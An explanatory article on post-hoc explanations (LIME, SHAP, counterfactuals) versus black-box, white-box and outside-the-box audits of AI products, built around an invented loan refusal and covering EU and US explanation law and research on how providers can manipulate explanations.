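# Can white-box and outside-the-box audits replace post-hoc explanations for assessing AI products?

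## What are post-hoc explanations, and what are black-box, white-box and outside-the-box audits?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, computed after the model has produced it. An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, and often of the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. Regulators encounter both when deciding whether an automated system that grants loans, screens job applicants or ranks search results is fit for use.

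Explanations are already routine in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* reports that three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI in 2024, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* adds that 81% of the respondents using AI employ some explainability method. Critics doubt that such methods are of much use in oversight. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that they fail when the explainer and the listener have opposing interests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls for examiners to look inside the model and at the records of how its developer built it.

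### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model and lends to anyone who reaches 60 points. An applicant earns £30,000, has missed two payments and has held her job for three years. She scores 48, and the bank refuses her.

The bank's secret formula starts at 30 points, adds 0.8 for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 6 for each missed payment and adds 2 for each year in the job. The average applicant, with an income of £40,000, half a missed payment and five years in the job, scores 69. This formula is invented to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A working credit model may have hundreds of inputs and no formula that fits on a page.

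*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a model near a single case. LIME generates many altered versions of the application, runs each through the model and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real application. The fit minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the altered applications z, where f is the bank's model, g is the linear model and π is the closeness weight, and g may use only a limited number of inputs. For this applicant, the output would be a short list showing that missed payments and low income counted most towards refusal, and that the short time in the job counted a little. The list describes how the model treats applications similar to hers and may be wrong for a very different applicant.

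SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides up the gap between the average prediction and this one. Here the gap is 21 points. For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's share is its weight times its distance from the average:

- income: 0.8 × (30 − 40) = −8
- missed payments: −6 × (2 − 0.5) = −9
- years in the job: 2 × (3 − 5) = −4

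The shares add up to −21. Dividing the points is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the bank also took off 10 points whenever an income under £35,000 coincided with two or more missed payments. If we start from a typical applicant and change the income first, the extra deduction appears only when we add the missed payments, so all of it is attributed to them. In the other order, all of it is attributed to income. SHAP averages over every possible order, so it attributes 5 points to each input. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares sum to the prediction, an absent input has a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Exact shares take a lot of computation when there are many inputs, so in practice the software approximates them.

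A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives nearly this case, in which the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. In the invented formula, the extra £15,000 adds exactly the missing 12 points. To find such a change, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises distance between the score and the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the real application x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

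The applicant could also gain 12 points by having two fewer missed payments. Which route is "closest" depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and missed payments by one, the income route has a distance of 1.5 and the payments route 2, so income is used in the explanation. If incomes typically vary by £5,000, the income route has a distance of 3, so missed payments are used. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals for this sort of reason.

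SHAP and the nearest counterfactual can give different explanations without either being wrong. SHAP gives missed payments the largest share of the difference between this score and the average, while the counterfactual may mention only income because changing income alone would have been enough to change the decision.

If the bank used a language model, it could also ask the model to explain its decision in words. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) studies this set-up, treating the model's answers as "unverified rationales" and checking them against SHAP values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes the same comparison on data that include loan repayment.

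### Models that a person can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation of this kind is usually a second model that approximates the first. She proposes using an inherently interpretable model instead, which its designers constrain so that people can follow how it works. The bank's points formula would become such a model if the bank published it. The applicant could then add up her own score and see every way to reach 60 without needing LIME.

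The formula is simple, but that does not help the loan applicant while it stays secret. Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict equally well. Her case for readable models is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, such as a loan application. She concedes that for images, deep learning has major advantages and interpretability is much harder to define, so readable models are not a solution for every AI product.

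### What an examiner can reach

An explanation is a piece of evidence that the provider, here the bank, usually produces for the applicant or for an examiner acting on the applicant's behalf. Access is what the examiner is allowed to query or inspect, and it can let the examiner compute explanations independently. LIME, for example, needs only the ability to submit applications and read the scores, so a regulator with that much access could run it without relying on the bank's version. Casper and colleagues note that deeper access allows further explanation methods and lets the examiner connect an explanation to the model's internal workings. Giving examiners more access therefore need not mean fewer explanations, but it changes who computes them and what the examiner can check them against.

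Casper and colleagues distinguish the following kinds of access.

| Access | What the examiner can reach | What this allows with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | Submit invented applications, change one entry at a time, compare groups, run LIME |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | See how near a refusal was to an approval, and use that to search for failures |
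| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, run indirectly, without being able to copy it | Trace which internal signals drive a score, search for failures using gradients, train the model further |
| White-box | The full model: weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, plus taking a copy of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Check whose loans the model learned from, what the bank tested and what it found |

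Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, activations are the intermediate values it computes for a given input, and gradients measure how the output changes when one of these values or an input changes slightly. De facto white-box access matters for policy because it lets an examiner analyse a model without being able to take a copy. The provider could keep the model on its own servers and let the examiner run analyses through a programming interface.

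White-box and outside-the-box access provide different information. An examiner with all of a model's weights may still not know where its training data came from. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data can yield models that behave very differently, so data alone cannot establish how the deployed model treats people. For this reason, they consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

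These terms have spread, but their meanings still vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) builds on Casper and colleagues but combines the two dimensions, pairing black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information and white-box with comprehensive information. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means access to logs, prompts and records of tool use but not the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would class much of that material as outside-the-box. Readers therefore learn little about an auditor's access from a report that describes it only as "grey-box".

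Regulators sometimes sort audits by method instead. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, distinguishes governance audits, which check whether the organisation had and followed the right policies; empirical audits, which check what outputs the system produces from given inputs; and technical audits, which examine the data, source code and methods. An empirical audit needs only black-box access. The other two rely heavily on outside-the-box material, and a technical audit may also need access to the model's internals.

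### The model and the product around it

The model gave the applicant 48 points, and she was refused because somebody at the bank had set the cut-off at 60. With a cut-off of 45, the same score would have got her the loan. None of the three explanations above accounts for the choice of cut-off.

The AI product is the model together with its instructions, filters, data sources, interface and the human procedures around it. In the bank's case, that might include a credit agency's data feed, a fraud filter and a loan officer who can overrule the score. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls this the "decision architecture" and says regulators care about all of it, including human review. Faults can enter through any part. Rudin calculates that if staff make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. Inspecting the model's weights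 would not reveal these errors.

The distinction affects what an audit covers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Cen and Alur point out that its rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone, the entire decision process or some part of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for judging one component in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole. They write about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but a bank regulator can make the same mistake.

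The bank may not hold the model it uses. According to Stephenson Harwood's summary, a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms had deployed were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022. An examiner may then need access from two companies, as Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior*: the bank for the cut-off and the procedures, and the supplier for the weights and the training data.

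### Who does the examining

Cen and Alur divide auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. An internal auditor works for it. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires. A third-party auditor is neither an employee nor a contractor, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit.

Other writers classify the same audits differently, which causes confusion. If the bank pays a consultancy to audit its loan model, Cen and Alur would call the consultancy external. *AI auditing* (2024) would call it internal, because it has a contract with the bank. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call its work a "second-party" audit, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) acknowledges that some people would call it third-party. Knowing who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can stop publication is more useful than knowing the label.

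These ties also tend to determine access. Internal teams may have the model and the whole training pipeline, while outside researchers often work with black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The most independent auditors therefore often see the least. A regulator with legal powers to demand data, code and interviews is an exception, though it may lack the staff to use those powers.

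### Four things an examiner may want to know

The question "Is this product acceptable?" is too vague to test. In the loan case, it breaks into at least four questions that require different evidence.

1. **Why did the bank refuse this applicant?** This is the question post-hoc explanations address. Wachter and colleagues list three things a person might want from the answer: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. A full answer may also have to cover the cut-off and anything the loan officer did.

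2. **Does the product work safely?** The examiner wants to know how often the scores are wrong, and how badly the product fails on unusual, mistyped or deliberately misleading applications. One applicant's explanation says almost nothing about this. It takes tests on many cases, including cases that somebody has designed to make the product fail.

3. **Does it treat groups lawfully?** A pattern across thousands of decisions can be invisible in each one. Wachter and colleagues, who favour explanations, still expect large-scale statistical analysis to be the best tool for finding systematic bias. They add a useful asymmetry. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, then race affected her result, but a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant. Whether a difference between groups is unlawful is a further, legal question.

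4. **Did the provider take due care?** This concerns people's conduct: what the bank knew, what it tested and why it went ahead. Cen and Alur, for all their support for black-box testing, say that it cannot speak to developers' intentions or establish whether they followed best practice. Two banks could run identical models with identical error rates, one having searched hard for problems and the other having ignored a warning from its own analysts. The difference would lie in the documents and in what the staff remember.

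## What does the law ask to have explained?

In both the European Union and the United States, a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant some explanation. The rules differ on what that explanation must contain, and none prescribes LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. EU law also requires instructions for the people who use an AI product and technical files for the authorities that supervise it. Anyone who proposes replacing explanations with audits has to say which of these duties an audit would fulfil.

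### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

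Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 applies when the data comes from the person, and Article 14 applies when it comes from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Article 15 lets her ask for the same information later, including after a refusal.

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, not in these articles. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues concluded that the GDPR created no general right to an explanation, and that the EU's highest court would have to settle the extent of the duties the regulation imposes.

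The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what the law requires to be explained. A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

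The agency owed CK an explanation even though it was the operator that had turned CK down. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

The court held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex.

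For a credit profile, the court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but a single one may not be enough. If the bank in the loan example tells the applicant only that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, she doesn't learn that the bank also considered her missed payments and her time in the job. The bank would come closer to the court's standard by saying that she needed £15,000 more income, two fewer missed payments or six more years in the job.

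The Vienna court that referred the case also wanted to know whether CK could check the explanation. Its expert had proposed that the agency give CK her data, the formula, the value it assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could test these, the agency would also provide a list of scores the formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this proposal. CK can see her personal data and the credit profile, and the agency has to explain why the profile differed from what it had told her. The explanation therefore has to be true, but CK gets little of what she would need to check it.

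The agency's main defence was that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

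### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right described above applies only to automated decisions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its duties on the AI product and its use. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists creditworthiness assessment among these, which would cover the bank's loan model, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as the bank's fraud filter.

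Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, separate the Act's explanation duties into three layers:

- **Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).** Before selling the system, the provider must draw up a file that shows authorities how it complies. The file covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the relevance of its parameters, along with its performance.
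- **Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14).** The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover its capabilities and limitations. The people overseeing it must be able to understand those limits, resist relying on the output automatically, and disregard or override it.
- **Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86).** A person whom a decision seriously affects may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

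Article 86 applies to decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so the bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer confirm each refusal. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the court's 2025 judgment, the GDPR covers fully automated refusals, so Article 86 applies mainly where a person takes part in the decision.

The explanation the law requires also covers more than a score. SHAP leaves out the cut-off of 60 and the loan officer's part in the refusal, both of which could well be main elements of the decision.

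### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III. The National Law Review counts credit assessment among these systems. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

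The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus does not list Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, among the postponed provisions. The amended text, as reproduced by the compliance company Holistic AI in *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for every provision without a date of its own.

It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet, for two reasons. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes the Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is among those postponed. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply. They must obey the Article 5 bans on certain practices, but the Act's other requirements bind them only if the system's design changes significantly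 from that date. Every credit model in use today falls under this exemption, because the high-risk rules for credit models start to apply on 2 December 2027. Read literally, the rule leaves today's applicants with no claim under Article 86, and a bank that never significantly changes its model might never owe an explanation. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

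A court could read the texts differently, because legislators could have named Article 86 if they wanted to postpone it, and its purpose is to protect people from decisions made now. Still, an applicant refused by an automated system in 2026 has a much stronger claim under the GDPR than under Article 86.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The main American duty is narrower and older. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone a lender turns down to a statement of specific reasons, whether a human or a machine made the decision. It covers only credit, so a rejected job applicant cannot invoke it. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot just cite internal standards or say that the applicant missed a qualifying score, as in "you scored 48 and needed 60".

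The official commentary on Regulation B is more detailed than EU law. The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors it actually scored, and it may not omit a principal reason. The commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason.

To choose the reasons, the lender may lawfully look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. In the loan example, these are missed payments (9 points short), then income (8) and years in the job (4), the same order as SHAP. The commentary also permits a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. If those applicants earn £38,000 on average, have missed one payment and have held their jobs for three years, they score 60.4 points.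 Compared with them, the refused applicant falls short by 6.4 points on income and 6 on missed payments, but by nothing on time in the job, so income becomes the first reason and her time in the job is no longer one.

The regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its algorithm is too complex or opaque. The Bureau also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must still be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The circular is guidance that the Bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

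### Does the AI Act require explanation methods?

Sovrano and colleagues believe that laws such as the AI Act implicitly require explanation methods, and they try to work out which methods suit which article. They translate each provision into properties an explanation should have. For Article 86, these are faithfulness (the explanation matches what the model computed), robustness (it does not change with trivial changes to the input), and brevity. They then rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and average the ratings, giving more weight to properties they consider mandatory.

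SHAP scores highest for Article 86, with 0.80 out of 1. It gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. The formula gives LIME only 0.40, mainly because LIME's random sampling can produce different explanations of the same case. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, gets about 0.67.

These figures are judgements. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the order of the methods, but that check did not test the ratings. SHAP's rating of 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation is open to question, because *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites work showing that developers can deliberately deceive both SHAP and LIME to hide discrimination. Sovrano and colleagues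 also warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

Other researchers think the premise is wrong. Bordt and colleagues found that the draft Act required transparency, and that explanation was at most one way to provide it. Draft Article 13 required enough transparency to interpret an output, and the preamble referred to a "certain degree" of transparency, to be achieved with documentation and instructions. Panigutti and colleagues (2023) similarly argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires explanation methods nor bans black-box models, and that it pursues its aims through documentation and human oversight.

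The final wording of Articles 11, 13 and 14 mostly supports them. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as an example of what overseers might take into account. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret outputs, but leaves the choice of measures open. A provider could meet these duties with good test results, clear statements of where the system fails and a well-designed interface.

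Article 86 is harder to fit into this view because it explicitly requires explanations. It was not in the draft that Bordt and colleagues examined. The GDPR also requires explanations, now that the court has ruled. Neither text specifies how to produce them. A bank that uses a readable points formula would not need SHAP values. A bank whose model nobody can read would still have to find out what moved the score in her case. It could run altered applications through the model, but that is itself a post-hoc explanation method. The law leaves the bank free to choose its model, but an opaque model makes some post-hoc explanation hard to avoid.

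### Who is owed what

| Owed to | Source of the duty | What they must receive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected person | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| The affected person | AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force since August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
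| The affected person | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| The user of the product, such as a bank and its loan officers | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions, known limitations, and the means to interpret and override outputs | From December 2027 for credit models |
| Authorities | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation that shows compliance | From December 2027 for credit models |
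| Authorities and courts | GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | Information that a company withholds from the person as secret | In force |

The duties to authorities leave the most room for audits. None of them depends on a feature attribution or a counterfactual, and an authority that examined the model and its records directly could learn more than the technical file contains. The Omnibus allows the European Commission's AI Office to order a company to provide both access to the systems the Office supervises and explanations of them.

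An audit does not fulfil the duties owed to the affected person. Even if a regulator inspected the bank's model and found it accurate and lawful, the bank would still owe the refused applicant her reasons under Article 15 or Regulation B. If the bank bought the model, it may also need information from the supplier to identify those reasons. Articles 13 and 14 should eventually require suppliers to provide some of that information, but they will not apply to credit models until at least December 2027. Until then, the bank can count on getting it only if its contract requires the supplier to provide it.

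## Why are a company's own explanations weak evidence?

The law requires a bank to explain why it refused an applicant but lets the bank choose how to compute the explanation. Bordt and colleagues think this freedom ruins the explanation as evidence. They argue that the bank and the applicant want different things from the explanation, and that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason to check the explanation against. The bank can therefore, without lying, pick the one that suits it from many defensible explanations.

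### Opposed interests

Some explanations go to people who share the provider's goals. A developer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, and so does a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues call these settings cooperative and think post-hoc explanations can be useful in them. A refused loan is an adversarial setting, because the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated, and the bank knows this when it chooses what to tell her.

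People trust a human expert's explanations partly because they can test them over the years, so an expert who expects more questions has a reason to answer correctly. An applicant usually gets one letter from a bank and has nothing to compare it with. A regulator deals with the same bank for years, which gives the bank more reason to be careful, but only if the regulator can catch a bad explanation.

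The bank's interests sometimes align with the applicant's. If it wants her back as a customer, it gains from telling her accurately what to change. Their interests diverge most when an accurate explanation would reveal something unlawful, which is also when an examiner most needs one.

### No single true reason

An explanation method can only use factors that are in the data. If smoking causes a disease and the records contain patients' ages but not their smoking habits, the explanation may give age as the reason. Even an honest provider can therefore give a misleading explanation.

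Even with complete data, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they address different questions about the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a model's prediction of whether one person earned more than $50,000, based on 12 inputs from US census data. SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the person's age, while DiCE, which here derived importance from counterfactuals, assigned the largest share to capital gains.

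Even a single explanation method can give a company many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit data, a public dataset with 20 inputs about people's credit history and circumstances, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Counterfactuals here are true statements of the form "you would have got the loan if...", and a bank can leave out any that embarrass it.

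The bank also chooses the model. On data about diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions and had similar accuracy. SHAP's explanations of the two models differed, even for patients who got the same prediction from both. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one model and tested them on another with similar accuracy. Fewer than half still worked. An applicant who followed the bank's advice could therefore still be refused if the bank had replaced its model in the meantime.

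In one experiment on breast cancer data, researchers trained a classifier properly, which reached 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels, which reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing.

These demonstrations used small public datasets. They show that such differences occur with ordinary methods and no attempt to cheat, but not how often they would occur among a bank's real customers.

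### Choosing the comparison group

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference dataset that somebody has to choose. For example, a simpler score than the bank's could be 2 × income + tenure, with income in tens of thousands of pounds and tenure in years. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has held her job for two years is at (3, 2) and scores 8. As with the bank's formula, each input's share is its weight times its distance from the mean in the reference dataset.

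| Reference group | Mean income and tenure | Income's share | Tenure's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing borrowers in her town | (3, 5) | 2 × (3 − 3) = 0 | 1 × (2 − 5) = −3 |
| Recent applicants nationwide | (5, 2) | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 | 1 × (2 − 2) = 0 |

Her short tenure accounts for the whole shortfall in her score when she is compared with borrowers in her town, but her income accounts for it when she is compared with applicants nationwide. The model, her score and the method of calculation are the same in both comparisons. A bank that would rather not discuss income can therefore choose to compare her with borrowers in her town.

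Bordt and colleagues built a similar toy case with two population groups. Switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another. An examiner who reads the bank's code could find out which reference data the bank used. She would have more trouble showing that the choice was wrong, because credit lending has no agreed criteria for choosing reference data.

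### What an attribution cannot reveal

Someone who reads that her income lowered her score by 8 points will probably conclude that earning more would raise it. She would be right about the bank's linear formula, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the attribution does not support this conclusion for more flexible models.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction on the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the share it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that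 adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

Suppose a bank gives 24 points for an income of £30,000 and 32 points for £40,000. To explain the score of an applicant who earns £30,000, it compares her with a single reference person who earns £40,000, so the attribution for income is 24 − 32 = −8. The points might rise steadily between the two incomes, or they might fall until £33,000 and then climb steeply, in which case a £2,000 raise would lower her score. The attribution is −8 either way, because it depends only on the points at those two incomes, and her question is about what happens just above her own.

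Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model has some behaviour, such as a score that rises with income. Sensitivity is the rate at which she detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which she correctly rules it out when it is absent, each measured on the least favourable model. For any rule she could use, they prove that

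specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof holds the model fixed near the applicant and changes it elsewhere so that the attribution can take any value.

This is a worst-case result. It requires a model flexible enough to behave this way, as most neural networks are, and it leaves open whether the models people actually train do so. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the input mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every explanation method was close to chance. Repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model did work, and anyone with black-box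 access can do this.

Correlated inputs also make it hard to rank which inputs matter most to a decision. Salary and income tax rise together, so one accurate model may rely on salary and another on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes when the bank retrains, and one that stays the same either misdescribes one of the models or leaves the pair unranked. The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

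### How a biased model can get an innocent explanation

An honest company might make any of the choices described so far, but a provider can also cheat. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slack and colleagues hid a model's discrimination from LIME and SHAP in 2020. Both methods rely on altered inputs, many of which are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A provider can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on realistic applications but behaves fairly on unrealistic ones, so that the explanation describes mostly the fair behaviour.

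Somebody who reads the code could find a device like that, but cherry-picking leaves no trace in the code. Hinns and colleagues consider all the explanations that a provider's models and methods could produce for a person, and the rule the provider uses to rank them. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the one this rule ranks first.

In one example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The lender's rule is to choose the explanation that changes the fewest things about the applicant. Under that rule, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, which changes two things. The lender wants to tell her instead that she would have got it if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older, which changes three. It can justify this by announcing a different rule, which chooses the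 explanation with the smallest overall distance from her application. After conventional rescaling, the explanation that leaves out gender has a distance of 1.025 and the one that includes it 1.044, so the new rule selects the one the lender wanted. An auditor who sees only the new rule finds that the lender followed it.

A lender could defend leaving gender out of its explanation by saying that the applicant can't act on it. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant as advice to her, but an examiner looking for discrimination needs the explanation that was left out.

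Hinns and colleagues then tested how easily an auditor could catch such a provider. They trained a random forest on census data, generated counterfactual explanations with DiCE, and had the provider avoid every explanation that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

| What the auditor has | What happened |
|---|---|
| The full stated procedure, including the code, the ranking rule and the random seeds | Under a smallest-distance rule, mismatches showed up within 10 cases. Under a fewest-changes rule, none showed up in 10 cases and 8 did in 100 |
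| Part of the procedure, for example without the random seeds | In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the provider's restricted explanations changed fewer inputs on average than unrestricted ones |
| Only the explanations | Detection was infeasible under almost all realistic conditions |

DiCE stops at the first change that works, so forbidding some changes sometimes leads it to a shorter explanation. This is why the 25 comparisons go against the expectation that a narrower search produces longer explanations. Changing only the random seeds often moved the quality scores more than the cherry-picking did.

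Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is extremely limited in practice, though their figures for full access are a little more encouraging. An auditor who had the whole procedure and checked 100 cases would have caught this provider. She still could not have caught a provider that tried several procedures, kept the most flattering one and disclosed it in full, because repeating the disclosed run shows only that the explanation could have come from it, not what other runs the provider discarded.

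Auditors do better if the provider has committed to a simple type of model. Retail banks, for example, have long used linear scorecards. If a bank claimed to use one, but its explanations implied that a higher income helped women and hurt men, an auditor could reject the claim from the explanations alone, because a linear model cannot produce that pattern.

### Could refused applicants check for themselves?

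Applicants, or a charity acting for them, might pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many letters they would need. LIME and similar methods describe the model only in a region around one person, so the group needs enough other people in that region to check whether the model treats them as described. The number of letters needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that the region covers. Thousands might be enough if that share is one in 1,000, but the group needs millions if it is one in a million.

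The regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset in which any linear explanation of certain cases is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the number in the German Credit data, that share is less than one person in a billion.

Explanations may be easier to check on real credit data than in this constructed case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that, on tables with few columns, people can check Anchors, a method that gives a range of values within which the decision stays the same. Their result does not cover SHAP, which doesn't define such a range. But they conclude that, in general, people who have only decisions and explanations cannot verify the explanations of complex models, and that doing so requires an auditor with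 more access.

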